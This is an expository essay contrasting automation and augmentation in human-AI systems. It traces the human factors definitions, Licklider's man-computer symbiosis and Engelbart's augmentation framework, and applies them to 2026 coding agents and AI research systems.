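# Automation and Augmentation: Two Ways of Framing Human-AI Systems

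## What automation and augmentation mean

Automation and augmentation are two ways of describing what a machine does for people. A machine automates when it does something that a person used to do, or could have done. It augments when it makes a person better at understanding a difficult situation and working out how to deal with it. Engineers have argued about computers in these terms since the early 1960s, and AI systems that write, program and carry out tasks on their own have revived the argument. The original definitions do not make the two mutually exclusive, although people often assume that a company must either replace its staff or "empower" them.

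### The two definitions

Automation usually means a device or system that accomplishes, partially or fully, a function that a human operator previously carried out or conceivably could carry out. This definition comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines around them. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave it in 2000, and the textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) still uses it. The operator is the person who runs, supervises or uses the machine, such as a pilot, a control-room engineer or somebody typing a letter.

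"Partially" means the definition covers machines that do only part of the work. "Conceivably could" means it also includes work that nobody ever did by hand, which makes it broader than some official definitions. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), part of its design standard, limits the word to functions that a human formerly carried out and that a machine now accomplishes independently. Software that summarises four hundred customer reviews for someone buying a kettle is automation under the 2000 definition but, strictly, not under the FAA's, because no one ever had that job, even though a person could have done it. Much of what AI systems do is of this kind, so the broader definition is more useful.

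The 2000 definition also doesn't require the machine to do the work well. Sheridan, in a separate essay also called *Automation*, defined the term more loosely as all the things machines can do to perform tasks for people faster, more accurately and more efficiently than people would. This makes success part of the definition, which is a problem because automation can fail. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, describe such a failure on an airliner leaving Los Angeles. The aircraft had a device that senses a loss of engine power and turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. A broken hose triggered the device on a healthy engine, the crew then shut down the other engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

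The definition of automation also leaves out what happens to the operator. A machine counts as automation whether the operator ends up more capable, bored, or out of work.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defined augmentation in a 1962 report and again in a shortened version the year after. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) wrote that augmenting a person's intellect means increasing that person's capability to approach a complex problem situation, gain the comprehension that suits his or her needs, and derive solutions. Comprehension can come sooner, be better, or reach a useful degree in a situation that was previously too complex. Solutions can come sooner, be better, or be found where the person could previously find none. Any mixture of these counts as an increase. Engelbart had in mind the problems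 of diplomats, scientists, attorneys and designers, whether those problems last twenty minutes or twenty years, and he excluded "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations".

Engelbart sought to improve the capability of a person together with their tools and techniques. A tool can therefore augment someone even if losing it would leave them no more capable than before they had it, or even less so. Better notation or training, both of which fit Engelbart's framework, can also augment a person without automating anything.

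Automation describes what happens to a function and augmentation describes what happens to a person, so a single change can do both. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a stylus that the writer sweeps along a line of old text to make the machine type a copy. This automates retyping, which was human work, but Engelbart wanted it because a writer who can rearrange drafts that quickly can follow more complicated trains of thought. Hornbæk and colleagues, who start from automation, find the same overlap. Their examples of sharing control with a machine include the automatic gearbox, which relieves the driver of a chore, and power steering, which amplifies the driver's strength.

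### Four familiar machines

A pocket calculator automates arithmetic completely. It also augments the person using it if doing the arithmetic by hand was limiting their work on a larger problem. An engineer who can compare thirty beam sizes in a morning will probably choose a better beam, and may learn how strength trades off against weight. The calculator automates the same function for a shopper checking a receipt, but only the engineer becomes better able to solve a complex problem.

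The spelling checker is a case of partial automation. Hornbæk and colleagues describe how the software finds and highlights doubtful words and leaves the writer to pick the correction. It is rather weak as augmentation, close to the isolated clever tricks that Engelbart excluded, though it might be much more for someone who avoids writing because of poor spelling. The word "augmentation" has also lost some of its meaning since 1963. Hornbæk and colleagues apply it to the phone keyboard that corrects wrongly pressed keys and so allows faster and sloppier typing, which is convenient but has little to do with comprehension.

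Both descriptions also apply to an autopilot, where more is at stake. It takes over functions that pilots otherwise perform by hand, such as holding a heading and an altitude. Earl Wiener, of the University of Miami, and Renwick Curry, of NASA, credited autopilots and similar aids with easing pilots' workload and widening safety margins. A crew using one can probably handle more during the flight, because it has attention to spare for the weather or a fault. But Wiener and Curry also heard from people in pilot training who had noticed skill losses in pilots who relied heavily on automatic equipment, and they found that many crew members regularly switched the autopilot off to stay in practice. These were impressions from people in the trade rather than measurements, and Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had cited lost flying skill as a factor. Still, the pilots evidently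 thought that an autopilot could help them do more while they used it but leave them less able to fly without it.

Satellite navigation is the hardest of the four to classify. It clearly automates work that the driver, or a passenger with a map, used to do, which was to work out where the car is and choose the route. Whether it also augments the driver is less clear. Visitors to a strange city can now reach addresses they might never have found, which looks like a solution where there was none before, but their understanding of the city need not improve. It may even get worse over the years, since Hornbæk and colleagues point to research suggesting that people who rely on navigation aids can lose spatial skills.

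Engelbart wrote of comprehension that suits a person's particular needs, so how much is enough depends on the person. Someone passing through for a weekend needs almost none. An ambulance driver who has to get around a flooded street when the signal drops needs a lot, and a device that only gives turn-by-turn directions doesn't provide it. Nobody can therefore say whether a product augments people without knowing who they are and what they are trying to do. Whether it automates a task is easier to judge from the machine alone.

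### Functions, tasks and jobs

The automation definition is about functions. A function is one piece of what has to happen for the work to succeed, described without saying who does it, such as keeping an aircraft at its assigned altitude. A task is a piece of work with its own result, such as flying the aircraft from Los Angeles to Denver, and usually takes several functions to complete. A job, such as airline captain, is the set of tasks an employer pays one person to do, along with the responsibility that goes with them.

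Writers often use "function" and "task" interchangeably. Hornbæk and colleagues, for example, use "task allocation" and "functional allocation" for much the same question of which parts of the work go to the person and which to the machine. This is mostly harmless, but using "function" and "job" interchangeably is not, because a machine can take over many functions without eliminating the job, or can turn it into a different job with the same name.

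Whether a machine counts as automation or augmentation can depend on whether one describes a single function or the crew's whole job, as the airliner of 1980 shows. Wiener and Curry thought microprocessors had made it entirely feasible to automate many of the functions that crews then performed by hand, and they did not consider an airliner with an empty cockpit technically out of reach. Yet they assumed that airliners would carry a human crew for the foreseeable future, because they judged that an empty cockpit would be socially and politically unacceptable. They took no side in the open controversy over whether automation could reduce the crew from three people to two, and a complete list of the automated functions would not have settled it.

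### Three fields, three aims

Part of the trouble with these words is that they come from research communities that wanted different things from computers.

Artificial intelligence began as an attempt to build machines that could do tasks people do. John McCarthy, a mathematician, coined the field's name for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans". The proposal presents humans as the ones who currently solve these problems. McCarthy later said, in a passage that Grudin (2009) quotes in *AI and HCI*,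 that the aim was to get away from studying human behaviour, except as a clue to effective ways of doing tasks.

Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) wanted better tools for a person who stays in charge. Jonathan Grudin, an HCI researcher who spent years in AI groups, thinks his branch of the field was set apart mainly by its focus on discretionary use, where the typical user has chosen to use the computer and can stop using a bad program. Programmers were the early model for this user, since most of them used computers because they enjoyed it. Designers cannot derive a good interface for such people from formal rules, so they have to test it with them early and often. HCI and AI also competed for money and talent. Grudin found that HCI languished when AI was in favour and did well in the "winters" when AI funding dried up.

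Human factors is the oldest of the three, and its goal was to make plants and aircraft run safely. Grudin's *Information Science and Human-Computer Interaction* (2016) traces its beginnings to the Second World War, when simple flaws in the design of aircraft controls and escape hatches led to lost aircraft and thousands of casualties, and psychologists began working on the equipment. The people they studied could not choose what they used. A pilot flies the aircraft the air force supplies and trains for it if necessary. The profession's current definition, reproduced in *Other Definitions of HF E* from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), names both human well-being and overall system performance as goals. Wiener and Curry wrote that the question about automation was no longer whether a machine could take over a function but whether it should.

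The FAA turned that "should" into rules. One of them lets designers automate a function only if doing so improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement. Because the FAA defines automation as a machine independently doing what a human formerly did, the rule makes sense only if "involvement" means the person's part in the whole task, including what he or she knows, decides and stays ready to do, while "function" means the part the machine took over. The FAA needed to describe both the work and the person's role to write a workable standard.

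A popular version of this history has just two sides. In *The Future of Work*, John Markoff, who covered computing for the *New York Times*, describes two laboratories that opened at about the same time in the 1960s, on either side of the Stanford campus. In one, McCarthy planned to replace human beings with intelligent machines, and in the other, Engelbart planned to extend what human beings could do. Markoff presents this as a choice that designers still face. This is a fair account of what the two men intended, but their intentions don't define automation or augmentation. Markoff's own example of the augmentation ideal is an engineer who helped to build Siri, the personal assistant on Apple's phones, and "personal assistant" is also a job that people hold. Markoff calls it a paradox that the same technologies can extend people and displace them. It is less of a paradox if the two words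 describe different things, and the person a technology extends may not be the person it displaces.

### One change to a billing program

Suppose a company has always charged customers for whole months and now wants to charge new customers only for the days they use. A programmer has to change the billing function, a named block of code in the company's software.

In 2026, the programmer can do this in four ways. The first is to type the new code. The second is to start typing and accept the completions that the editor offers, a line or a few lines at a time. The third is to discuss the problem with an AI assistant, which answers questions and drafts code, and decide what to do with each reply. The fourth is to hand the whole request to an AI agent, which carries out many steps by itself towards a goal. The agent finds the billing code, edits it, runs the tests, fixes what fails and returns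 with a finished change.

Hornbæk and colleagues use "agent" more broadly, for any technology that can do things on its own, including software that acts only when the user gives it input. By that definition, the assistant is also an agent. The narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes assistants, where the programmer chooses the next step, from agents, where the software mostly does.

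As a programmer moves from typing code to delegating the work, the machine takes over more of the task's functions. This shift is visible in the software, but the programmer's own capability need not change in the same order. A programmer who questions the assistant closely may learn why the company calculates refunds before tax, and then spot a mistake in the plan. Another may paste in the same assistant's draft without reading it. A third may give the agent a routine edit and spend the afternoon working out what happens to a customer who joins on the 31st.

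## Licklider's man-computer symbiosis

J. C. R. Licklider was an American psychologist who studied hearing and turned to computers when his research outgrew what he could calculate by hand. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed that a person and a computer should work together on a problem so closely that the computer could influence the person's thinking as it happened. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it means two unlike organisms living in close association. His example was the fig tree, which depends on one species of insect for pollination, while the insect's larva depends on the fig for food.

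Licklider wanted computers to help while a person is still working out what the question is. A computer of 1960 could work on a problem only once somebody had formulated it completely, and it stopped if something came up that the programmer had not foreseen. He also wanted computers to keep pace with events. To illustrate how slow the process was, he imagined someone directing a battle who formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and, next week, receives a sheet of paper 20 feet long and full of numbers, after the battle is over.

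### Who helps whom

Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two arrangements that already existed. In one, the "mechanically extended man", a phrase he borrowed from J. D. North, the operator supplies the initiative, the direction and the standard of success. The machine, such as a crane or a telescope, only extends the operator's arm or eye.

The "humanly extended machine" reverses this. Engineers try to automate a whole system, fall short, and bring in people to do the rest. Licklider had in mind large computer centres such as SAGE, the US Air Force's air-defence network, where computers combined radar reports into a picture of the sky. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, quotes his 1958 complaint that SAGE was "too much a matter of men aiding the machine". Most of its operators did tasks that had proved impractical for the computer.

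In a symbiosis, both partners contribute to the thinking, and people have their part because they are good at it. Licklider contrasted this with artificial intelligence working alone, which already existed in limited form. A program by Herbert Gelernter proved plane geometry theorems about as fast as Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes.

Licklider used "automation" to mean replacing people. By the broader definition from human factors, his symbiosis contains a great deal of automation. In his plan, the computer augments the scientist largely by automating tasks such as plotting graphs, although *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) credits him with a future in which computers would augment human intellect "rather than simply automate tasks". Kita's more careful reading is that Licklider opposed complete automation, including the automation of decisions, but encouraged automating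 the procedures that support decisions.

The same categories help sort claims about AI today. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) observes that AI companies now present their systems as discoverers in their own right, rather than as instruments like the microscope. The symbiosis Licklider proposed differs from both the microscope, which belongs with the mechanically extended man, and a discoverer that needs no scientist, which is artificial intelligence alone.

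### The time study of 1957

Licklider's evidence that the partnership was worth building came from observing his own work. According to Rheingold (1985), he was frustrated that his model of how the brain perceives pitch had become too complex to work out by hand in a reasonable time. He looked for a study of how scientists and engineers spend their hours, like the time-and-motion studies of manual work, and found none. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he kept a record of what he did during the hours he regarded as work.

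Licklider found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, make a decision or learn something he needed to know. This covered searching for information, calculating, plotting graphs, teaching an assistant to plot them, and working out what followed from a set of assumptions. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, but each experimenter had measured the ratio of speech to noise differently. He spent several hours making the figures comparable, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he had been choosing what to attempt largely by how much clerical work it would involve.

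If a computer had done all the preparation instantly, Licklider could have worked through at most six or seven times as many questions in the same hours (1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7). Being able to take up problems he would otherwise have avoided might have been worth more. That is close to what Engelbart meant by finding solutions where a person could previously find none.

The 85 per cent figure is a weak measurement. Licklider was the only subject, and he also made the observations and decided what counted as thinking. He admitted that the sample was inadequate. Keeping the record took so much time that he abandoned the detail he had planned, and the paper gives neither the total hours nor a breakdown by activity. He hoped that his pattern was not typical but feared that it was. A researcher with less data to plot might have arrived at a very different figure.

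Treating preparation and insight as separate is also a problem. In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), Licklider recalled spreading about a hundred sheets of a student's graphs across the floor of a university building and looking down at them from a mezzanine, where the pattern was obvious. He said that such things happened frequently, and that one often knew how the work would come out before quite finishing it. If so, some of the understanding came during the drudgery, and a machine that removes the drudgery may also remove some of the understanding. Licklider did not draw this conclusion, and his time study could not have tested it.

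### The division of functions

Licklider gave people the leading role. They would set the goals and supply the motivation, "at least in the early years". They would ask the questions, form hypotheses, and think of mechanisms, procedures and models. They might half-remember, for example, that somebody had done relevant work in about 1947, and have an idea which journal it was in. They would define the criteria, judge the computer's output and guide the general line of thought. They would also handle very improbable situations when these arose. Licklider pointed out that the combined probability of such situations is often far too large to neglect.

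The computer would turn hypotheses into testable models and test them against data. The person might describe the data only roughly, then confirm their relevance once the computer had found them. The computer would also calculate, run simulations, plot graphs and answer questions. It would make elementary evaluations of proposed courses of action when there was enough information for a formal statistical analysis. It would do as much diagnosis, pattern-matching and judging of relevance as it usefully could, but would have "a clearly secondary status in those areas".

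Human factors researchers already had lists comparing people with machines, the best known by the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951. In 1988, Licklider summarized his own division as "mainly heuristic versus algorithmic", meaning that people would work by rules of thumb and educated guesses, and computers by exact procedures. He also expected the two contributions to blend so completely in many operations that they would be hard to separate. The division was therefore less tidy than its description in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, which calls it clear and complementary.

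### The same list in 2026

AI systems now do everything that Licklider gave to the computer, and a good deal of what he gave to people.

**Remembering the literature** has shifted from people to computers. Licklider did not expect computers to store all scientific papers, so people would still have to recall a half-remembered article from, say, 1947. The journalist 张 (2026), in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, describes a case in which researchers at Imperial College London asked Google DeepMind's AI co-scientist, a team of AI agents that proposes scientific ideas, how bacteria exchange DNA across species. The researchers withheld their own unpublished results. Using only published work, the system took about two days to produce an explanation that broadly matched what they had concluded from years of experiments.

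**Forming hypotheses and thinking of models** has also largely moved from people to machines, as the Imperial case shows. As early as the 2000s, a robot called Adam generated hypotheses about yeast genetics, ran the experiments and interpreted the results, though *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that people had engineered its model of the organism and its search space in advance. Newer systems are less restricted. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) presents Auto-PSYCH, which devises psychological theories and runs experiments to test them. Its theories predicted human behaviour better than the leading published ones in three classic areas of cognitive psychology.

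Computers no longer have a secondary role in pattern-matching. 半月谈's *AI科研成果井喷，人类科学家何为* (2026) lists it among the things AI is good at, along with large-scale search and formal derivation. Their role in recognising relevance is less settled. A Stanford geneticist gave an AI system called Kosmos a dataset of 30 million rows, and it ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. After she corrected it, it found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed before. This is almost exactly the procedure Licklider described, in which the person says which data matter and the machine does the rest.

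How far computers can take over **evaluation** depends on the field. In mathematics, a computer can check a finished proof. Some 10,000 agents in OpenAI's system worked for about 88 hours to answer a famous question about whether a fluid's flow can become infinitely violent in finite time. The system then took about 17 more hours to put the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. In biology, Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, each test is slow and costly and settles only part of the question. Research papers fall somewhere between. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that predicts conference acceptance decisions about as well as human reviewers do. This automated reviewer evaluates in Licklider's sense, but the conference's reviewers still define the criteria, which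 he listed as a separate function.

People still handle most **improbable situations**, at least in the laboratory. In a test in July 2026, an AI system called Biomni planned a gene-editing experiment. The plan ran from choosing the DNA sequence to checking whether the insertion had worked. Biomni did not do the bench work, where unforeseen things happen. Ross King, a computational biologist at Cambridge, compares AI-written protocols to a soufflé recipe in the hands of an inexperienced cook. People are still necessary here, but a scientist who carries out Biomni's plan because Biomni can't do physical work is closer to an operator at SAGE than to the partner Licklider described.

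**Goals and questions** are the most disputed item. The review *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (August 2026) found that AI systems rarely decide for themselves which scientific problems are important. The AI co-scientist, for example, works towards objectives that scientists give it. There are exceptions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* ran groups of agents with neither a fixed problem nor an evaluator. *A Human-AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior* (2026) reports that the AI in a joint project introduced a new problem unprompted. Finding candidate problems may already be easier than judging the results. One system mined about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers and selected 77 results by automated grading, but experts reviewed only fifteen, and one later turned out to be known already.

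In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect people to remain central to framing problems, critical judgment and accountability, while AI explores and executes. This is largely Licklider's division of labour, except that the machine now forms hypotheses.

### The argument for coupling

Licklider's case for symbiosis has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People and computers have dissimilar strengths.
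2. Dissimilar strengths can supplement each other.
3. So a close coupling of the two will do better than either alone.

To show how people and computers differ, Licklider described computers as very fast and accurate but bound by their programs, and people as slow and error-prone but flexible, able to change what they are doing when they learn something new. Each could easily do things that were difficult or impossible for the other.

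In the summary of his 1960 paper, Licklider claims only that the partnership will perform intellectual operations much more effectively than "man alone". An unpublished 1957 manuscript, which Kita quotes, makes the stronger claim that scientists and machine together form "a more effective system than either the human or the mechanical parts alone". The difference hardly mattered in 1960, because a computer alone could do so little scientific thinking that any competent pair would beat it. Now a pair may do better than the person but worse than the machine. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* reports that AI assistance typically improves people's performance, but that pairs rarely outperform their better member.

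Even if both premises are granted, the conclusion depends on how well the person and the computer are coupled. Licklider wrote that their cooperation would be of great value "if successful in integrating" the strengths of the two sides. The differences that make a computer useful to a person also make it hard to work with. Computers of the time were too fast and too expensive to wait while one person thought, so he wanted many users to share each one. They also needed every step spelled out, whereas people give each other goals. Much of the 1960 paper is about removing such obstacles, and an AI agent that accepts a goal in ordinary English has removed a large one.

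Of Licklider's premises, the one about dissimilar strengths weakens once machines become good at formulating problems. Computers are still faster and more accurate than people, but formulating problems was the most important thing that people did well and computers did badly. Dissimilar strengths can still supplement each other, but the person has fewer to contribute.

Licklider's own programme pushed in this direction. He wanted computers to help formulate problems, and a machine that is very good at helping someone do that may eventually do it alone. He seems to have accepted that the division of work would change, since in the 1957 manuscript he saw little reason to restrict either partner to the role it seemed to have at the outset.

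*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Mohseni, 2026) offers another reason to keep people in charge of the questions. Mohseni argues that science exists partly to give people a lasting, shared understanding of the world in the service of human ends, so accountable people should judge which questions matter even if AI does the research better. This argument doesn't require people and computers to have dissimilar strengths. It supports Licklider's division of labour, but not his prediction that the pair will perform better.

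Licklider still expected programs to be "supplementary to one's own capabilities, rather than competitive" in *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968), which he wrote with Robert Taylor and which Digital Systems Research Center reprinted in *In Memoriam* (1990). The paper extends the partnership from one person and a computer to groups of people working through computers. It defines communication as "cooperative modeling", in which people build and compare a shared model of what they are discussing, and predicts online communities based on common interests rather than location. It also describes OLIVER, a program that would act on its owner's behalf in minor matters, and warns that the network could widen intellectual inequality if only a favoured few had access.

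### "10 or 500" years

Licklider did not expect symbiosis to be permanent. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions then considered exclusively its own. Partly to avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration [thinking] to machines alone", though he gave no date. By writing "other", he counted himself among the enthusiasts.

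Licklider had practical reasons to avoid a quarrel over AI. Kita describes symbiosis and AI as competing research agendas for the Air Force, which funded Licklider's work. In 1961, Licklider recommended that the Air Force support both. He later became the first director of the Pentagon office that paid for much of America's computer research. Four of the first nine organisations it funded received money for AI.

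Licklider expected "a fairly long interim" before machines dominated, in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. To gauge its length, he started with an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance until 1980. That left about five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it. He added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500", but that those years should be intellectually the most creative and exciting in human history.

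Licklider's figures of 10 and 500 years are estimates of how long people would use symbiosis once they had it. They are not a forecast of when machines will dominate all thinking, which is a much higher bar than doing much thinking of military significance. If symbiosis had been ready in 1965, as he supposed, the period of use would have ended in 1975 on the short estimate and would end in 2465 on the long one. That range is too wide for anything AI does in 2026 to prove him wrong.

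## Engelbart's augmentation of human intellect

Licklider asked how to divide work between a person and a computer, whereas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, started with the person alone and asked what the ability to solve problems consists of. He doubted that most people were limited by their intelligence. Much of what people can do depends on inventions they get from their culture, such as the alphabet, long division and the filing cabinet, and engineers can redesign these inventions.

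The Air Force Office of Scientific Research and Engelbart's own institute paid for the report. It combines theory with fiction in which a friendly researcher called Joe demonstrates a computer system from several years in the future. The 1963 version, which Rowena Swanson of the same Air Force office extracted from the report, includes the theory but not Joe's demonstration.

### The four means

Engelbart called the things that extend a person's abilities "augmentation means", and sorted them into four classes:

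1. Artifacts are physical objects that people design for comfort, for handling materials or for handling symbols. A pencil and a computer are both artifacts.
2. Language is the way a person divides the world into concepts, together with the symbols that stand for those concepts. Arabic numerals belong here.
3. Methodology is the methods, procedures and strategies with which a person organises work towards a goal.
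4. Training is the conditioning that makes a person skilled enough with the other three for them to be of practical use.

Engelbart called the whole arrangement the H-LAM/T system, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. In his view, this system has the capability and does the work. His example was a person with ordinary senses, muscles and brain who comes from a culture without cars or telephones. That person can't drive through traffic or call a committee meeting, and having a car wouldn't help much without the training to use it.

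A change in one of the means tends to force changes in the others. *Historic Firsts*, a history from the Doug Engelbart Institute, gives the example of the car, which led to speed limits, driving licences, highway patrols, suburbs and the term "mph". By the same reasoning, a company that gives its staff an AI assistant but leaves their training and procedures alone has changed only one of the four means and should probably expect only part of the benefit.

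### From pencil strokes to policy

Engelbart described work as a process hierarchy, in which every process of thought or action contains smaller ones. Muscle movements make a pencil stroke, strokes make a letter of the alphabet, and letters make a memo. Writing the memo may be a small part of organising a committee, which may be a small part of changing a policy. He argued that people can take only small steps in understanding or action, and that they solve large problems because the augmentation means break those problems into manageable steps.

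Each step draws on one of three kinds of capability. An explicit-human capability, such as composing a sentence in one's head, operates entirely inside the person. An explicit-artifact capability belongs to the artifact and works without human intervention. A composite capability combines the two. Writing Engelbart's memo takes five steps: planning, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing the copy and distributing it. Someone writing a single paragraph can do the first three mentally and needs tools only for the last two. In a long and difficult memo, all five may be composite, because the writer plans on paper and goes through several drafts.

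Engelbart used the term "executive capability" for the ability to call on the right steps in a particular order and at particular times. This ability can come from habit, strategy, prejudice, a learned method or intuition. Planning, selecting and supervising are all executive processes, and Engelbart thought they contained the system's entire methodology.

### The writing machine

Engelbart's main illustration of how a change low in the hierarchy can spread was a typewriter with a copying stylus. The machine prints ordinary text, using special ink and slightly altered characters to carry a code that the stylus can read. The machine stores what the stylus reads, so the writer can sweep the stylus over text much faster than the machine types and let it catch up during pauses for thought.

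On its own, this saves some retyping. But because rearranging a draft is so easy, the writer can put thoughts down in any order and sort them later. Reading them over prompts new ones, and when the draft gets too tangled, the writer can quickly make a reordered one. It also becomes worth keeping special files to use in current work, and those files allow more complex procedures. A new ability at the top of the hierarchy can also give a purpose to a low-level ability that the person could not previously use.

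Engelbart had felt the need for such a machine himself. For eight years he had kept notes on edge-notched cards, one thought to a card, and used a needle to pull out the ones he wanted. He once tried to write a project memo this way. He sorted the cards into piles for the memo's specification, organisation and content, and found that each pile needed sorting again along similar lines. Copying statements from card to card was so tedious that he wished for a device to transfer strings of words. He also lost track of which statements depended on which. This is one man's account of one memo, so as evidence it is about as weak as Licklider's time study. It still illustrates the mechanism, because Engelbart could think of a better way to organise the memo but the clerical work kept him from using it fully.

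Joe's computer removes that burden. He links each statement in an argument to the statements it rests on, and the computer draws the argument as a network. When he points at a statement, the computer shows its grounds or what follows from it. In Engelbart's terms, the new artifact has made a new language practical, and the language has brought a new method of checking reasoning.

A modern word processor does everything Engelbart's hypothetical writing machine would have done. Most people would probably call copying and pasting a convenience. It is hard to say whether it has made their thinking more complex, as he expected, or has just led them to write longer documents.

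### A pencil tied to a brick

Engelbart also tried the reverse, making a writing tool worse. He fastened a pencil to a brick and compared writing a passage with it to using an ordinary pencil and to typing. Writing with the brick was slower and less precise. People had to write larger to go faster, and writing the passage twice tired an untrained hand and arm.

Engelbart speculated that in a civilisation whose only pencils handled like bricks, commerce and government would have kept records differently, fewer people would have bothered with calculations or long written arguments, and written symbols would have evolved to need less movement. He offered this in support of what he called the Neo-Whorfian hypothesis. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that a culture's language limits its view of the world. Engelbart added that people's means of handling symbols outside their heads directly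 affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work.

The brick example supports only the first step of this argument. It shows that a bad tool makes writing harder, which was not in dispute. The effect on a whole culture's thinking remains a guess, and Engelbart assumed the hypothesis only "for the sake of discussion".

### Automation inside the scheme

An explicit-artifact process is automation by the human factors definition whenever a person could have carried it out. Engelbart's scheme therefore contains a great deal of automation, and he himself wrote of "automating the H-LAM/T system". He presented the computer as the start of a fourth stage in human thinking. People had first thought in concepts, then in symbols, and then with symbols they could write down. In the fourth stage, a machine would move and transform the symbols for them.

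Engelbart expected automation to reach the executive processes too. He compared these to a chain of contractors, each of whom plans a job, hires subcontractors and supervises them, until somebody at the bottom does the actual work. One person with limited talent has to do the planning and record-keeping for every contractor in the chain, so coordination leaves less time for the problem. In the 1963 version, Engelbart noted that artifacts had so far played an explicit part only in the lower-order capabilities. He expected significant gains even if a computer only made the executive processes more effective.

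Joe's computer tracks his progress through a plan and points out some occasions for changing it. It also reviews his working methods with him for about five minutes every hour. But Joe can change his mind at almost any point. He explains that the more complex a process becomes, the more a person's contribution depends on the freedom to be "disorderly".

In two passages the computer does more of the directing. In one, Joe compares it to a helper who follows a complicated procedure and hands a person only the steps that are too hard for the helper. Neither needs to understand the whole procedure. In the other, Joe wants a name and a definition for a new category, and the computer runs the session, choosing each question based on his previous answers. Joe says the computer is now "in the executive seat". Engelbart had already imagined a machine that sets the order of the steps, including the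 person's. Joe still decides when to start such a routine, though, and he uses it for something he is trying to work out.

### When an agent does the planning

The AI agent that changes a company's billing program chooses nearly all the steps and their order, which is executive work in Engelbart's sense. Some agents pass parts of a job to other agents, which makes the chain of contractors almost literal. The programmer stays at the top of the hierarchy, wanting the change, specifying what would count as correct, and accepting or rejecting the result.

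Engelbart's vocabulary can still describe this. A composite process has become largely an explicit-artifact process with an executive layer of its own, and the programmer and the agent together form an H-LAM/T system that can do more than before. But one of his assumptions no longer holds. He assumed that the human makes the key decision that solves a complex problem. The basic purpose of everything the system does up to that point is to develop the person's "mental structure", roughly his or her understanding, until he or she can make that decision. When an agent works out by itself why refunds are wrong and corrects them, the key decision happens in the artifact, and nobody's understanding need have developed at all. (Whether a correct result that nobody understands can count as augmentation is a separate question.)

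Engelbart gave reasons both for and against handing over the plan. His contractor model supports it, because coordination is a burden and talent is scarce. But Joe recalls that his group at first treated defining categories and making plans as chores to finish quickly so they could get on with the work, and later began to think these chores might be the most significant part of it. An agent that plans well frees people for better things if planning is mostly overhead, but it also takes away some of their understanding if they come to understand a problem largely by planning how to attack it. Engelbart could hold both views because no computer of his time could take over the whole plan. A programmer in 2026 has to decide case by case, and can probably keep a good part of the understanding by arguing with the agent's plan before the agent starts work.

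### Ashby's amplifier and a later restatement

During Engelbart's study, people joked that he was looking for an "intelligence amplifier". The phrase came from W. Ross Ashby, a mathematically minded British psychiatrist who published a design for one in 1956, in a volume that McCarthy co-edited. TIME's *Science* compared the idea to a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the driver's muscle power. Ashby began by remarking that any long enough random sequence contains all the answers, so the difficulty is picking out the right one.

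Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* defines amplification as increasing the power to select appropriately beyond the intelligence of whatever controls the process. A chess computer can play no better than its programmer if the programmer lists every good move for it. A computer that works through more alternatives, remembers its successes and failures, and decides faster and better can outplay the programmer.

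Ashby's amplifier can choose better than the person who built it, which makes it closer to artificial intelligence working alone than to Joe at his screen. Engelbart at first rejected the term "intelligence amplification" because he wanted to match existing human intelligence to its problems, not make people more intelligent. He later accepted it, provided that the amplified intelligence was understood to belong to the whole H-LAM/T system. An agent that writes better code than its user is an amplifier in Ashby's sense even if it works without the user, whereas Engelbart's sense requires the user to be part of the system being amplified.

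Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, applied Engelbart's aim to machine learning, in which a computer learns internal representations from examples. They proposed interfaces that let people work with those representations directly, for instance to explore possible fonts or sketches. The model automates the drawing, and the designer gains new operations to think with. In Engelbart's scheme, this changes language as well as an artifact. In a passage quoted in *Cognitive Artifacts*, they contrasted this approach with "outsourcing cognition" and described the goal as changing "the substrate of thought itself". By that standard, handing a whole request to an agent is outsourcing. *Cognitive Artifacts* also singles out tools such as the abacus, which people can internalise until they think better even without it. Engelbart's definition of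 augmentation does not require a tool to have this lasting effect.

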